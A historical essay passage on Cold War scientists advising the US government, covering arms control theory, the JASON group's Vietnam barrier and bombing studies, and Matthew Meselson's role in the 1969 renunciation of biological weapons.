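Much of the thinking that followed took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and RAND held a summer study there in 1960, and Harvard and MIT then ran a joint seminar. Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist, drew on these discussions in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as any military cooperation between possible enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Disarmament was one way to do this, but a country could also replace vulnerable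 weapons with ones that were harder to destroy.

The Washington–Moscow hotline was a simple application of the idea. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct teletype link in June 1963. Schelling had suggested something similar, but so had the State Department official Gerard Smith and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*. The crisis probably did more to bring about the hotline than any of their suggestions.

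The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 depended more on the theory. Missile defences work best against the weakened retaliation of a country that has already been hit. In the example above, a defence that cut S from 80 to 40 would halve the level of suspicion at which striking first looked better. The treaty limited each side to two defended sites, and the two governments later reduced this to one.

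### How much of this was RAND's

Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) gives the best-known explanation of how these ideas reached a treaty. He credits an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and about what governments should do. Since no two countries had fought a nuclear war, leaders had no experience to learn from and relied on the experts' theories and models. In Adler's account, the experts developed the theory in the United States, and the US government made it the basis for negotiations. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, and both governments wrote them into the ABM Treaty.

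Adler treats this community as an alliance of several factions and doesn't give RAND all the credit. The physical scientists who advised presidents were at least as important. One was Jerome Wiesner of MIT, Kennedy's science adviser, who also wrote the memo behind the order for coded locks. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences let American and Soviet scientists argue about these questions in private. At a Pugwash meeting in 1964, American physicists made the case against missile defence, but the Soviet participants were mostly unconvinced. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967 and failed to persuade him.

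Within two years the Soviet government was ready to negotiate. Soviet scientists may have brought the argument back to Moscow, as Adler's account suggests. But the Soviet government also doubted its own defences and had reason to fear a race against American technology. In Washington, the Senate came within one vote of stopping President Nixon's missile defence programme in August 1969, which gave him a reason to trade it away while it still had bargaining value. The experts' theory gave both governments a good argument for a deal they also wanted for other reasons.

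Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases had started much of this thinking, but he took the opposite side in its main practical test, campaigning for Nixon's missile defence in 1969. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Counterforce and Vietnam

RAND analysts also refined counterforce targeting, aiming at the enemy's weapons and sparing its cities, at least at first. William Kaufmann and his colleagues hoped this could save millions of lives if deterrence failed. But an enemy may see weapons that can destroy its missiles as preparation for a first strike, because they reduce the retaliation an attacker would face. McNamara, who had brought several RAND analysts into the Pentagon, publicly adopted the idea in 1962. He later backed away from it, partly because the Air Force was using it to ask for more missiles.

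Schelling's ideas about bargaining also influenced the bombing of North Vietnam. He had written that the power to hurt is valuable because people will change their behaviour to avoid pain. In *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Schelling played a crucial part in formulating the strategy of punitive bombing, and that President Johnson and McNamara adopted his concept in early 1964. According to Kaplan, when Schelling discussed the plan with John McNaughton, a former Harvard colleague who was now at the Pentagon, neither could say exactly what North Vietnam should do to make the bombing stop, or how Washington would know that it had complied. Schelling advised that the bombing would succeed within a few weeks or not at all, but the campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, went on for more than three years.

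Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), a politics blog, argued that critics have overstated Schelling's role in the bombing. It was replying to the sociologist Todd Gitlin, who had linked Schelling's game experiments to millions of deaths in Southeast Asia. Johnson did have generals and officials urging him to bomb who did not rely on game theory. But if Schelling gets credit for the hotline because he suggested it early, the same standard should apply to his role in the bombing.

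### The break with Kissinger

By 1970 Schelling was openly against the war. On 8 May, about a week after Nixon sent troops into Cambodia, he led a dozen Harvard professors to Washington to protest. Kinsley's *Twelve Professors Visit Washington* covered the trip for the student newspaper. Most of the professors had advised presidents. George Kistiakowsky had been Eisenhower's science adviser and later worked on the electronic barrier that the JASON scientists proposed for Vietnam. Francis Bator had held part of the job that their Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger now had as Nixon's national security adviser. Bator said, "The inside game is over as far as we're concerned."

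Kistiakowsky still thought official channels were often the most efficient way to change things, but he had decided they were hopeless here. They had not been hopeless six months earlier, when Nixon renounced biological weapons after another Harvard professor pressed the case with Kissinger. This time the visitors broke the rules that had kept them welcome by telling newspapers about the meeting beforehand, refusing to talk off the record, and asking Congress to restrain the president.

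Kinsley describes the meeting in *I think we have a very unhappy colleague-on-leave tonight*. Schelling told Kissinger that the professors could not decide which was more frightening, that Nixon had not realised he was invading another country or that he had. Kissinger said he understood their concern and could explain the decision to their satisfaction if they would let him speak off the record. They refused, so he assured them that Nixon was keeping to his timetable for withdrawing from Vietnam. David Packard, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, asked them to wait six weeks. That evening Schelling said he had found the meeting with Kissinger deeply moving but did not know whether it had made any difference.

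In the game described earlier, L, the value to the government of keeping the professors, was close to zero. Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, said that he held consulting posts in which no one had consulted him for two years. He also thought there was already so much discontent inside the government that academic resignations would be "no big deal".

Others had more to give up. The Harvard Crimson reported that Halperin, Schelling's co-author, had resigned as a consultant to the National Security Council so he could speak freely against the war. William Watts left the council's staff after a furious argument with Alexander Haig, according to the oral history archive ADST. Two more of Kissinger's aides, Anthony Lake and Roger Morris, resigned without publicly giving their reasons.

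None of these departures demonstrably changed the policy. American ground troops left Cambodia by the end of June, but Nixon had already promised that they would. The professors' lobbying may have helped in Congress, though Senator Edward Brooke told the professors on the morning of their visit that a bill to cut off money for operations in Cambodia would surely pass. The Senate passed it, but the House resisted, and a weaker version that barred ground troops became law in January 1971. By then people had been protesting across the country for months, and the protests had grown after National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University four days before the professors' trip. American planes kept bombing Cambodia until August 1973, when Congress cut off the money.

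## The JASON scientists and the electronic barrier in Vietnam

Four years before George Kistiakowsky went to Washington to protest with Schelling, he helped organise a secret study of the war. Its members told the Pentagon that bombing North Vietnam was not working, and they designed a belt of mines and sensors across the routes into the South as an alternative. The Pentagon developed the sensors but continued the bombing.

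The scientists worked through JASON, a group of academics who hold security clearances and spend part of each summer on classified problems for the US government. It started in 1960, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Washington, and has had between 30 and 60 members. Unlike RAND's analysts, its members have university jobs to go back to, so they can quit without being left unemployed. In the 1960s the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that worked for the Pentagon, ran the group.

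### The 1966 summer study

*Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, the Defense Department's own secret history of the air war, traces the idea for the barrier to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, rather than to JASON. Fisher wrote to the Pentagon official John McNaughton in January 1966. He thought the bombing had failed to break North Vietnam's will, and that the United States could stop bombing if it could block the infiltration routes on the ground. Six weeks later, McNaughton passed a lightly edited version to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. It included a suggestion to announce that all bombing of the North would end once infiltration and opposition to building the barrier had ceased.

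That spring Kistiakowsky and three other professors from Harvard and MIT offered to spend the summer studying technical aspects of the war. McNamara accepted, and asked them to include a "fence" across the infiltration trails among their subjects. The group grew to 67 people, 20 of them IDA staff. They met in Wellesley, Massachusetts, in June for ten days of briefings by senior officials, then split into four teams to study technical questions, leaving the politics aside.

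The JASON scientists reported at the end of August that the bombing "had had no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry worth hitting. Most of the weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, and the forces in the South needed so few outside supplies that moving them took only a small part of the transport network. Soviet and Chinese aid also covered the losses. Intelligence analysts put the damage at about $86 million by mid-July 1966, while that aid was worth between $250 million and $400 million in 1965 alone.

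The scientists doubted that heavier bombing would do better. They also objected to how officials judged success. Analysts counted what the bombs destroyed, and planners assumed that enough destruction would eventually persuade Hanoi to give up, but nobody had worked out how it would do so. The scientists saw no firm basis for saying that any feasible level of effort would be enough.

Their barrier had two parts, one against people on foot and one against trucks. In the first, aircraft would scatter small "Gravel" mines over a rugged, almost unpopulated area about 100 kilometres long and 20 wide, running west from the demilitarised zone between the two Vietnams into Laos. Acoustic sensors would pick up the explosions, and patrol planes listening around the clock would call in aircraft to drop cluster bombs and more mines. In the second, the scientists wanted a sensor every mile or so along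 the usable roads in another area, with strike aircraft ready to respond.

Each month the system would need about 20 million Gravel mines, 10,000 cluster bombs, 1,600 sensors and 500 strike sorties (single flights by one aircraft). It might also need 25 million aspirin-sized bomblets, designed to make a noise that the sensors could detect when someone stepped on them. The scientists estimated the cost at $800 million a year, most of it for mines and cluster bombs.

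The barrier was proposed as an alternative to bombing, but it also required a good deal of bombing. American aircraft were then flying about 12,000 attack sorties a month over North Vietnam, in a campaign that McNamara's staff estimated cost at least $250 million a month. Replacing that campaign with the barrier would have meant far fewer air strikes at roughly a quarter of the cost, whereas adding the barrier to it meant more strikes and another $800 million a year.

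The scientists didn't expect the barrier to work for long without improvements. They foresaw a "battle of the barrier", in which the North Vietnamese would clear mines, fool the sensors or go around it through Cambodia, and the Americans would keep adding better equipment. They also warned that even a completely successful barrier might have no visible effect for some time, because nobody had good figures for how many troops and supplies were getting through.

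### How the Pentagon adopted half of it

McNamara heard the scientists' conclusions on 30 August and flew to Massachusetts a week later to hear more. On 15 September he put Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in charge of a task force to build the barrier. The scientists wanted to stay involved. JASON members had pressed for a full-time task force and suggested IDA as a suitable place to run it, according to a book on General William Westmoreland's libel suit against CBS, quoted by the blogger bfeldman68 (2018). Several of them, including the physicists Richard Garwin and Murph Goldberger, joined the task force's scientific advisory committee, according to Ann Finkbeiner's history *The Jasons*, quoted by bfeldman68 (2008) in *Columbia University's IDA Jason Project 1960s Work*.

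The military disliked the plan. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had replied to the original idea in April that a barrier would tie down seven or eight divisions and could take four years to finish. In September he called the new version "impracticable". The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that the money would come out of their existing programmes. Westmoreland, the commander in South Vietnam, was less opposed by October, but McNaughton reported that Westmoreland still feared the barrier was mainly an excuse to stop the bombing and "shudders" at that prospect.

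On 14 October McNamara recommended that President Johnson build the barrier, hold the bombing at its current level, and consider a halt later, "at the proper time". The Joint Chiefs objected even to this, calling the bombing one of the president's two trump cards. In November Johnson refused to increase the sorties over the North, though he allowed more by B-52s, and work on the barrier went ahead.

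The scientists contributed to this change in practice. The Pentagon's historians thought the scientists' reports had "a powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara, and much of the analysis reappeared in what he told Johnson in October. But McNamara also had his own reasons. That summer he had backed a big campaign against North Vietnam's fuel depots, which failed. In September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency jointly reported that the North had no fuel shortage and no insurmountable transport problems. He had also been interested in a barrier since the spring. He was looking for a way out when the scientists gave him a detailed plan backed by their considerable prestige.

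The restraint lasted about three months. In February 1967 Johnson approved mining North Vietnam's waterways and attacking its main steelworks. By the end of April American aircraft had also struck power plants in Haiphong and two fighter bases.

Different people had to act on the two parts of the scientists' advice. McNamara could start the barrier himself, and did so about two weeks after the briefing. Ending the bombing required Johnson to overrule his commanders during a war, weeks before congressional elections. The barrier was also easier for the military to accept once it no longer replaced the bombing.

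An adviser in this position controls the design but not how it is used. The Pentagon could adopt the sensors without accepting the argument that had made them attractive to people who wanted less bombing. Fisher's proposal had at least linked the barrier to an end to the bombing, by suggesting a public promise about when it would stop. The long extracts from the scientists' reports in the Pentagon Papers describe mines, aircraft and costs in detail but do not make the barrier conditional on a bombing halt.

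The scientists probably could not have enforced a condition on their help. They had no contract term to rely on, and others could have built sensors from their plans. They also could not easily have complained to anyone else. Outside McNamara's office, only the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Walt Rostow at the White House received copies of the reports, so few people in Washington could have known that the Pentagon had adopted only half the advice.

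### From barrier to Igloo White

McNamara announced the barrier to the press on 7 September 1967. By then, according to *The Story Behind the McNamara Line* (Brush, 1996), its main purpose was to sound an alarm when North Vietnamese troops crossed, so that aircraft and artillery could attack them.

The United States never fully deployed the barrier. In early 1968 North Vietnamese forces surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh, and the Air Force diverted the sensors to help defend the base and assist the bombing, according to Physics Today's *The Jasons*, a review of Finkbeiner's book. Garwin and another physicist, Henry Kendall, flew to Vietnam that February to see how the equipment was working. In a passage reproduced by bfeldman68, Finkbeiner writes that the sensors found the enemy at night, in fog and in jungle so accurately that American forces could attack with artillery and aircraft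 alone. The sensors helped the Marines at Khe Sanh and also gave commanders a new reason to bomb.

The bombing of the North eventually stopped, but it took a military shock to move President Johnson, even though the scientists had been right earlier. A second JASON study, in December 1967, was blunter than the first. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) quotes its conclusion that North Vietnam was "a stronger military power than before the bombing", having received more than four times as much in aid as it had lost. McNamara drew on this work in his last annual statement to Congress on 1 February 1968, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*. The Tet offensive had started two days earlier, with attacks on almost every major city in South Vietnam. The Pentagon's historians thought Tet had shown that bombing could not cut off men and supplies,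 and that this helped bring about Johnson's partial halt at the end of March.

Johnson ended the remaining attacks on the North that autumn. On 15 November 1968 the United States began Commando Hunt, a bombing campaign against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos. The sensors were used mainly there, in a system called Igloo White. Aircraft dropped acoustic and seismic sensors along the trail, and other planes circled overhead to relay the signals to a centre in Thailand. Analysts there used two IBM mainframes to work out where trucks were moving, then helped direct strike aircraft towards them. Correll, in *Igloo White*, puts the number of sensors on the trail at 20,000. In a limited sense Washington had now done what Fisher wanted, ending the bombing of the North and relying on the barrier, but much of the bombing had moved to Laos.

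By late 1966, before the system existed, its estimated cost had risen from $800 million to $1 billion a year, and the Joint Chiefs suspected it would go higher. The system's effect is harder to establish. In early 1969 the Nixon administration asked its agencies to assess the air war. Military and civilian analysts agreed that bombing destroyed 12 to 14 per cent of the trucks observed moving through Laos and 20 to 35 per cent of the supplies, but they disagreed completely about whether this mattered. The Joint Chiefs and the command in Saigon thought North Vietnam could not replace the losses. The CIA and the defense secretary's office thought it could do so easily, because the forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day from outside.

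The arithmetic supports the civilian analysts. If we take the worst case for Hanoi in both ranges, the forces in the South need 15 truckloads a day and bombing destroys 35 per cent of what is sent. Hanoi could still get 15 truckloads through by sending about 23. The civilian analysts also found that the North Vietnamese were using less than 15 per cent of the capacity of the roads under attack, so the roads had plenty of room for the extra trucks.

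The Air Force later claimed far more, reporting over 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1970–71. CIA analysts heavily discounted that total. The scientists had criticised this kind of measure in 1966 because it counted damage without showing what the damage achieved. The Senate staff study concluded in 1972 that bombing the supply routes had made it slower, harder and more expensive for Hanoi to supply the war, but had not stopped it from doing so.

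### The nuclear study

Four JASON physicists gave the Pentagon a different kind of advice on nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1966, Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest using one now and then, "just to keep the other side guessing". According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, Dyson and his colleagues Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright were so appalled that they decided to study the question systematically.

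In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues evaluated the military consequences of using such weapons, including what would happen if the other side used them too, against targets such as the American helicopter park at An Khe and the harbour at Da Nang. Kucia, in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*, quotes their finding that using nuclear weapons would bring "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost". They also wrote that the political effects of using them first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic", a passage reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*.

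The United States used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but it is hard to give the physicists credit for that. Levi, in *JASON's Tactical Lessons*, writes that policymakers shelved the option after the report, but admits that nobody knows how seriously they had considered it. If they never had, the study prevented nothing. It also didn't stop officers from secretly planning for the possible use of nuclear weapons around Khe Sanh in 1968, about a year after the physicists finished, in an operation called Fracture Jaw. Johnson cancelled the operation as soon as he found out, according to 19FortyFive, a defense news site. He may not have known about the JASON report when he did.

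The study had one advantage over the barrier proposal because it gave the Pentagon nothing to build. Officials could follow its advice or ignore it, but they could not take a useful part and use it for another purpose.

### The members and their critics

Kistiakowsky cut his ties with the Pentagon in early 1968 in protest against the war, but his departure made no visible difference to the barrier. By then the scientists had handed over the design and Starbird's task force had its own engineers, so the project lost very little when an adviser left. If the scientists ever had leverage over how the military used the sensors, it was probably in the summer of 1966, before they delivered the plans.

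The public learned much more about JASON's part in the war when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers in 1971. In the spring of 1972 protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where several members taught, and demanded that they leave the group. In June demonstrators in Paris stopped the Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann, another member, from giving a lecture. The protesters condemned the scientists for an electronic battlefield that some JASON members had seen as a way to reduce the bombing. Physics Today's reviewer still credits those members with "constructive intent", but the electronic battlefield affected people in Laos regardless of that intent.

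Dyson later said that JASON had not really done the barrier work, which he attributed to a separate group called "JASON East". His claim has some basis, since professors from Harvard and MIT had started the summer study, and the Pentagon ran it through JASON partly because a contract was available. But Garwin, Goldberger and other JASON members went on to advise the task force, so it is difficult to separate the group from the project. Memories of the period may also be unreliable. Seymour Deitchman, who was involved in the 1966 study, warns readers of *An Insider's Account* that nearly forty years may have distorted his memories.

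### The 2019 contract

JASON survived the protests and kept advising the government for decades. At a congressional hearing on 9 April 2019, Representative Jim Cooper disclosed that the Pentagon had ended JASON's contract. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, called this "a startling blow" to independent scientific advice. The Pentagon said it no longer needed the group's advice, according to the International Business Times' *Will JASON Group Find New Sponsors After Pentagon Ends Academics' Contract*. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reported that the Pentagon might still use JASON for later work on electronic warfare, but that the group would have to compete with other contractors for it.

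Other agencies had commissioned studies for that summer but could not pay for them without the Pentagon's contract. Ellen Williams, JASON's vice chair, warned of "a very real chance" that the group would in effect disband. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, provided a contract lasting until January 2020, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). Members of both parties in Congress protested to the Pentagon in May. That December, FAS (2019) reported, Congress rejected the cancellation in the annual defense bill, told the department to expect a similar contract under a different office, and asked JASON for new studies of electronic warfare and a replacement warhead.

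JASON was also useful to customers outside the Pentagon, who were able to keep it going when the Pentagon lost interest. The scientists of 1966 had no other audience for their advice on bombing. The National Nuclear Security Administration later renewed its own contract for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Renews JASON Contract*. JASON has continued to work for civilian agencies, and in 2024 the National Science Foundation published JASON's advice on protecting American research from foreign interference.

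## Scientists and the 1969 US renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, had been arguing against these weapons since 1963, and his appeal to Henry Kissinger succeeded six months before Schelling's failed. Unlike the JASON scientists, who had given the Pentagon something to build, Meselson wanted it to get rid of weapons, and it mostly did.

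### Fort Detrick

The American programme began during the Second World War at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Maryland. According to *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, the programme's founders mainly feared a German biological weapon, although Japan was much more active in the field. Vogel's dissertation on Detrick describes how prominent civilian microbiologists organised the wartime research and continued to advise the military during the Cold War.

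By the late 1960s the Army had stocks of the agents that cause anthrax, tularemia (rabbit fever) and several other diseases, along with fungi for destroying crops. In 1943 President Roosevelt had promised that the country would not use gas first, and officials took this to cover germs too. But in 1956 the Army dropped the retaliation-only rule from its field manual. In *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) blame constant pressure from the Army's own specialists, who ran a publicity campaign for their weapons in 1959. Combined spending on chemical and biological weapons more than tripled during the Kennedy administration and reached $300 million a year by 1964.

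### Meselson's two routes

The new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Meselson for the summer of 1963 to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about the subject and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he remembered asking the officer who showed him around Fort Detrick why the Army made anthrax spores. The officer said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

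Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was an excellent reason for the United States not to make them. The country could afford nuclear weapons and most others could not, so it had nothing to gain from introducing a cheap way to kill a city's population. He also had moral objections, but a general could accept this argument without sharing them.

His report had no effect at first. He had put a lot of secret information into it to give it authority, which meant few people could read it, and the agency filed it away. The agency's director asked McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, to take up the subject, but Bundy replied that the White House was too busy.

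Meselson avoided publicity for the next few years because he worried it would interest other governments in the weapons. He changed his mind in 1966, when American forces were using herbicides and tear gas on a huge scale in Vietnam. With his colleague John Edsall, he organised a petition asking President Johnson to review the whole policy on chemical and biological weapons, stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam, and restore the promise not to use either kind first. They approached political moderates before liberals, expecting the liberals to follow. About 5,000 scientists had signed by the time the petition went to the White House in February 1967, but Johnson seems to have ignored it.

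Nixon's election gave Meselson a better route, because he knew Kissinger. By Meselson's account, they ran into each other at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal microbe. The Meselson Archive lists Kissinger's letter of thanks, dated June 1969.

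It is less clear how close Meselson and Kissinger were. Meselson recalled in old age that they had eaten lunch together and had sat in Kissinger's office complaining about how cold Harvard was while both were going through divorces. But after the New York Times called him Kissinger's close friend and neighbour in November 1969, Meselson (1969) wrote, apparently to Kissinger, "I don't even know where you lived in Cambridge." He may have been trying to spare Kissinger embarrassment.

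Meselson also tried to persuade Congress. On 30 April 1969 he spoke to a closed session of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, J. William Fulbright, said the senators had come "to be educated". The committee released a censored transcript, *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), that June. Meselson's security clearance helped because he could check that no secret information contradicted his case, though he never published any secrets.

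### How the review worked

The same day, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Kissinger for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Kissinger ordered the review in May. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers, includes a note from Laird reminding a subordinate that Laird himself had requested the study.

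Each agency sent its views to an interdepartmental group, which combined them into one report. The Defense Department was late, so Kissinger extended the deadline to October. He chaired a meeting on 30 October to review the draft. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), list attendees from the State and Defense departments, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, the arms control agency and the White House science office. They asked for seven changes, and the revised report went to Nixon and his senior advisers on 18 November.

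For the October meeting, the staff of the National Security Council had summarised four options for biological weapons.

| Option | Staff's assessment | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full capability, including lethal agents | Programme would have to grow; political cost unacceptable | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep only agents meant to incapacitate | Of use mainly in striking first at poorly defended forces | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
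| Research for attack and defence | Political cost high; value in attack doubtful | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for defence only | Would let the US back a British draft treaty | All the other agencies |

The Joint Chiefs argued that the Soviet Union was working on both chemical and biological weapons, and that the United States needed to be able to respond in kind without using nuclear weapons. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee replied that biological weapons were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to act, which made them a poor choice for a country that already had nuclear weapons. The Defense Department's own systems analysts largely agreed with the panel.

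Laird withdrew the Chiefs' paper. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), the main study of the decision, emphasises the influence of the PSAC scientists. Meselson's own role is less clear, because Primack and von Hippel wrote that he took no direct part in the review, while a later case study by Tucker and Erin Mahan lists him as a member of the panel.

Laird also hoped that giving up biological weapons would protect chemical ones. He feared that opponents of biological weapons would go after chemical weapons too, so he wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare. At the meeting on 18 November, only General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended biological weapons, and he did not press the point. Nixon told the group that "the public relations aspect is very important."

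### Toxins

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins. Bacteria make botulinum toxin, but the toxin is not alive, so officials could class it as either biological or chemical. Mauroni (2014) notes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* that a Navy captain had to explain to Kissinger what a toxin was.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins. Kissinger favoured a compromise that would ban toxins made by living organisms but allow those made by chemists. In January 1970, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson 1970) urged Kissinger to treat all toxins as biological weapons, arguing that the country "would lose nothing of important value". The paper also borrowed a line from a Washington Post editorial writer, who had asked how the president could "renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism". Nixon renounced all toxins, however they were made, and Meselson says Kissinger later told him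 that only the passage on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon.

Primack and von Hippel wrote that this went further than any of Nixon's government advisers had recommended, though Meselson remembers the State Department taking the same position as he did. His story of the decision is second-hand and more than fifty years old. Still, he reports that Kissinger's copy of the paper is covered in an assistant's markings, so someone at the White House read it closely. This is the best evidence that one scientist changed the outcome, although the stakes were low because the Joint Chiefs had no immediate use for toxins and mostly wanted to keep the option of research.

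### Why Nixon gave them up

The staff summary concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They take days to work, so they are of little use on a battlefield, and in an all-out war they would add little to nuclear weapons. Meselson told Statecraft that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any of the armed services to buy one, and that he didn't think any had ever been "standardized", or approved for use. But he had said the opposite in an earlier PBS interview, *Dr. Matthew Meselson*, so the services were probably more interested than he later remembered.

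Tucker doubted that officials thought the weapons were useless. In *Biological warfare*, his review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's popular history *The Biology of Doom* (1999), he pointed out that secret field trials had shown how many people the weapons could kill. He thought it more plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" and wanted other countries to believe that such weapons were not worth the effort. Meselson had been making a similar argument since 1963. Nixon publicly cited the danger of global epidemics, but Tucker dismissed this reason because the American agents were not contagious.

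Regis gives more weight to an accident. On 13 March 1968 nerve gas drifted away from a test at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and killed more than 6,000 sheep. The Army denied responsibility, then gradually admitted it over fourteen months. Tucker objected that the gas was a chemical weapon, and Nixon kept chemical weapons. The accident therefore does little to explain the decision, but it helps explain why there was a review. In February 1969 a television documentary on the weapons prompted Congressman Richard McCarthy to investigate them. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the report that went to Nixon, began its account of the controversy with accidents and problems in testing, transport, disposal and overseas storage.

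The next item in that report was tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Tucker thought criticism of the war was another likely factor in Nixon's decision. Nixon could answer some of that criticism by giving up weapons that American troops were not using, while still letting them use tear gas and herbicides.

Cost explains very little of the renunciation. The staff summary described biological agents as relatively cheap and gave the example of 16 tons of wheat rust, which the government replaced each year for $800,000.

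Mauroni, who directed an Air Force centre on unconventional weapons, disputes that the weapons were worthless. He argues that chemical and biological weapons gave leaders an option between conventional and nuclear war. This argument is reasonable for nerve gas, which acts within minutes, but weaker for a disease that takes days to appear.

Scientists probably did less to start the review than the accidents, the journalists and Laird did. They gave civilian officials a technical case to set against the Joint Chiefs' advice. Laird might have reached the same result without them, since his own analysts agreed. The full ban on toxins seems less likely to have happened without Meselson.

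### What happened to the weapons

The Army destroyed its stocks of anti-personnel agents at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, between May 1971 and May 1972, and finished destroying the anti-crop agents in 1973. Part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre, and the Food and Drug Administration took over the production plant at Pine Bluff for work on toxic chemicals. The Army kept a defensive laboratory at Detrick. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger ordered an annual review of the remaining research but also allowed work on offensive aspects of biological agents where planning a defence required it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether such work goes beyond what defence requires.

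The CIA did not fully comply. In 1975 a Senate investigation led by Frank Church revealed that the agency still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and a little cobra venom. A mid-level official had kept them without the director's knowledge.

The American decision cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which grew out of the British draft. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections.

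The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years Meselson considered their explanation plausible. After President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been and showed that the wind had carried the spores from the plant.

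Meselson influenced the US government, the only one he could reach. As far as is publicly known, the United States has kept to its renunciation for more than half a century, but neither the renunciation nor the treaty restrained the Soviet Union.

### The weapons that commanders still wanted

Critics had less success with chemical weapons. In their 1967 petition, scientists had asked for an end to chemical warfare in Vietnam, and government staff admitted in their summary that troops were using tear gas well beyond its original "humanitarian" purpose. But tear gas made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American losses, and Nixon let its use continue. President Ford renounced the first use of tear gas and herbicides in war, with exceptions, only in April 1975, two years after the last American combat troops had left Vietnam.

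The US gave up herbicides sooner. In 1970 Meselson led an expedition to South Vietnam for the American Association for the Advancement of Science and returned with photographs of dead mangrove forests. His team briefed the White House that December, and about two weeks later the administration announced that it would phase out spraying. By then the American commander, General Creighton Abrams, and the ambassador had asked Washington to let them stop destroying crops. When the Army later surveyed officers who had seen the results of defoliation, on average they rated its military value as "slight". The scientists were opposing a programme that its users no longer valued much, and aircraft had already sprayed almost 10 per cent of the country.

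Even after making a concession, the Army could take years to act on it. In 1969 it planned to send 27,000 tons of chemical weapons across the country by rail and sink them at sea. George Kistiakowsky chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel on the plan, insisted on choosing its members himself, and included Meselson. Two days after the panel reported, the Army agreed to destroy the nerve gas bombs in Colorado instead. Four years later the mayor of Denver discovered that the Army had not started destroying them.

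Meselson's independence helped him persist. Harvard paid his salary, and he consulted for an agency with no stake in the weapons, whereas the military paid RAND's analysts and the JASON scientists to advise it. He could therefore petition a president, brief senators and still write to Kissinger. But independence had not been enough to make his 1963 report succeed, and it did not help the other 5,000 people who signed the petition. His advice to others is to "go to the top", though he doubts he could have done so without knowing Kissinger.

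## Codes of conduct in the private security industry

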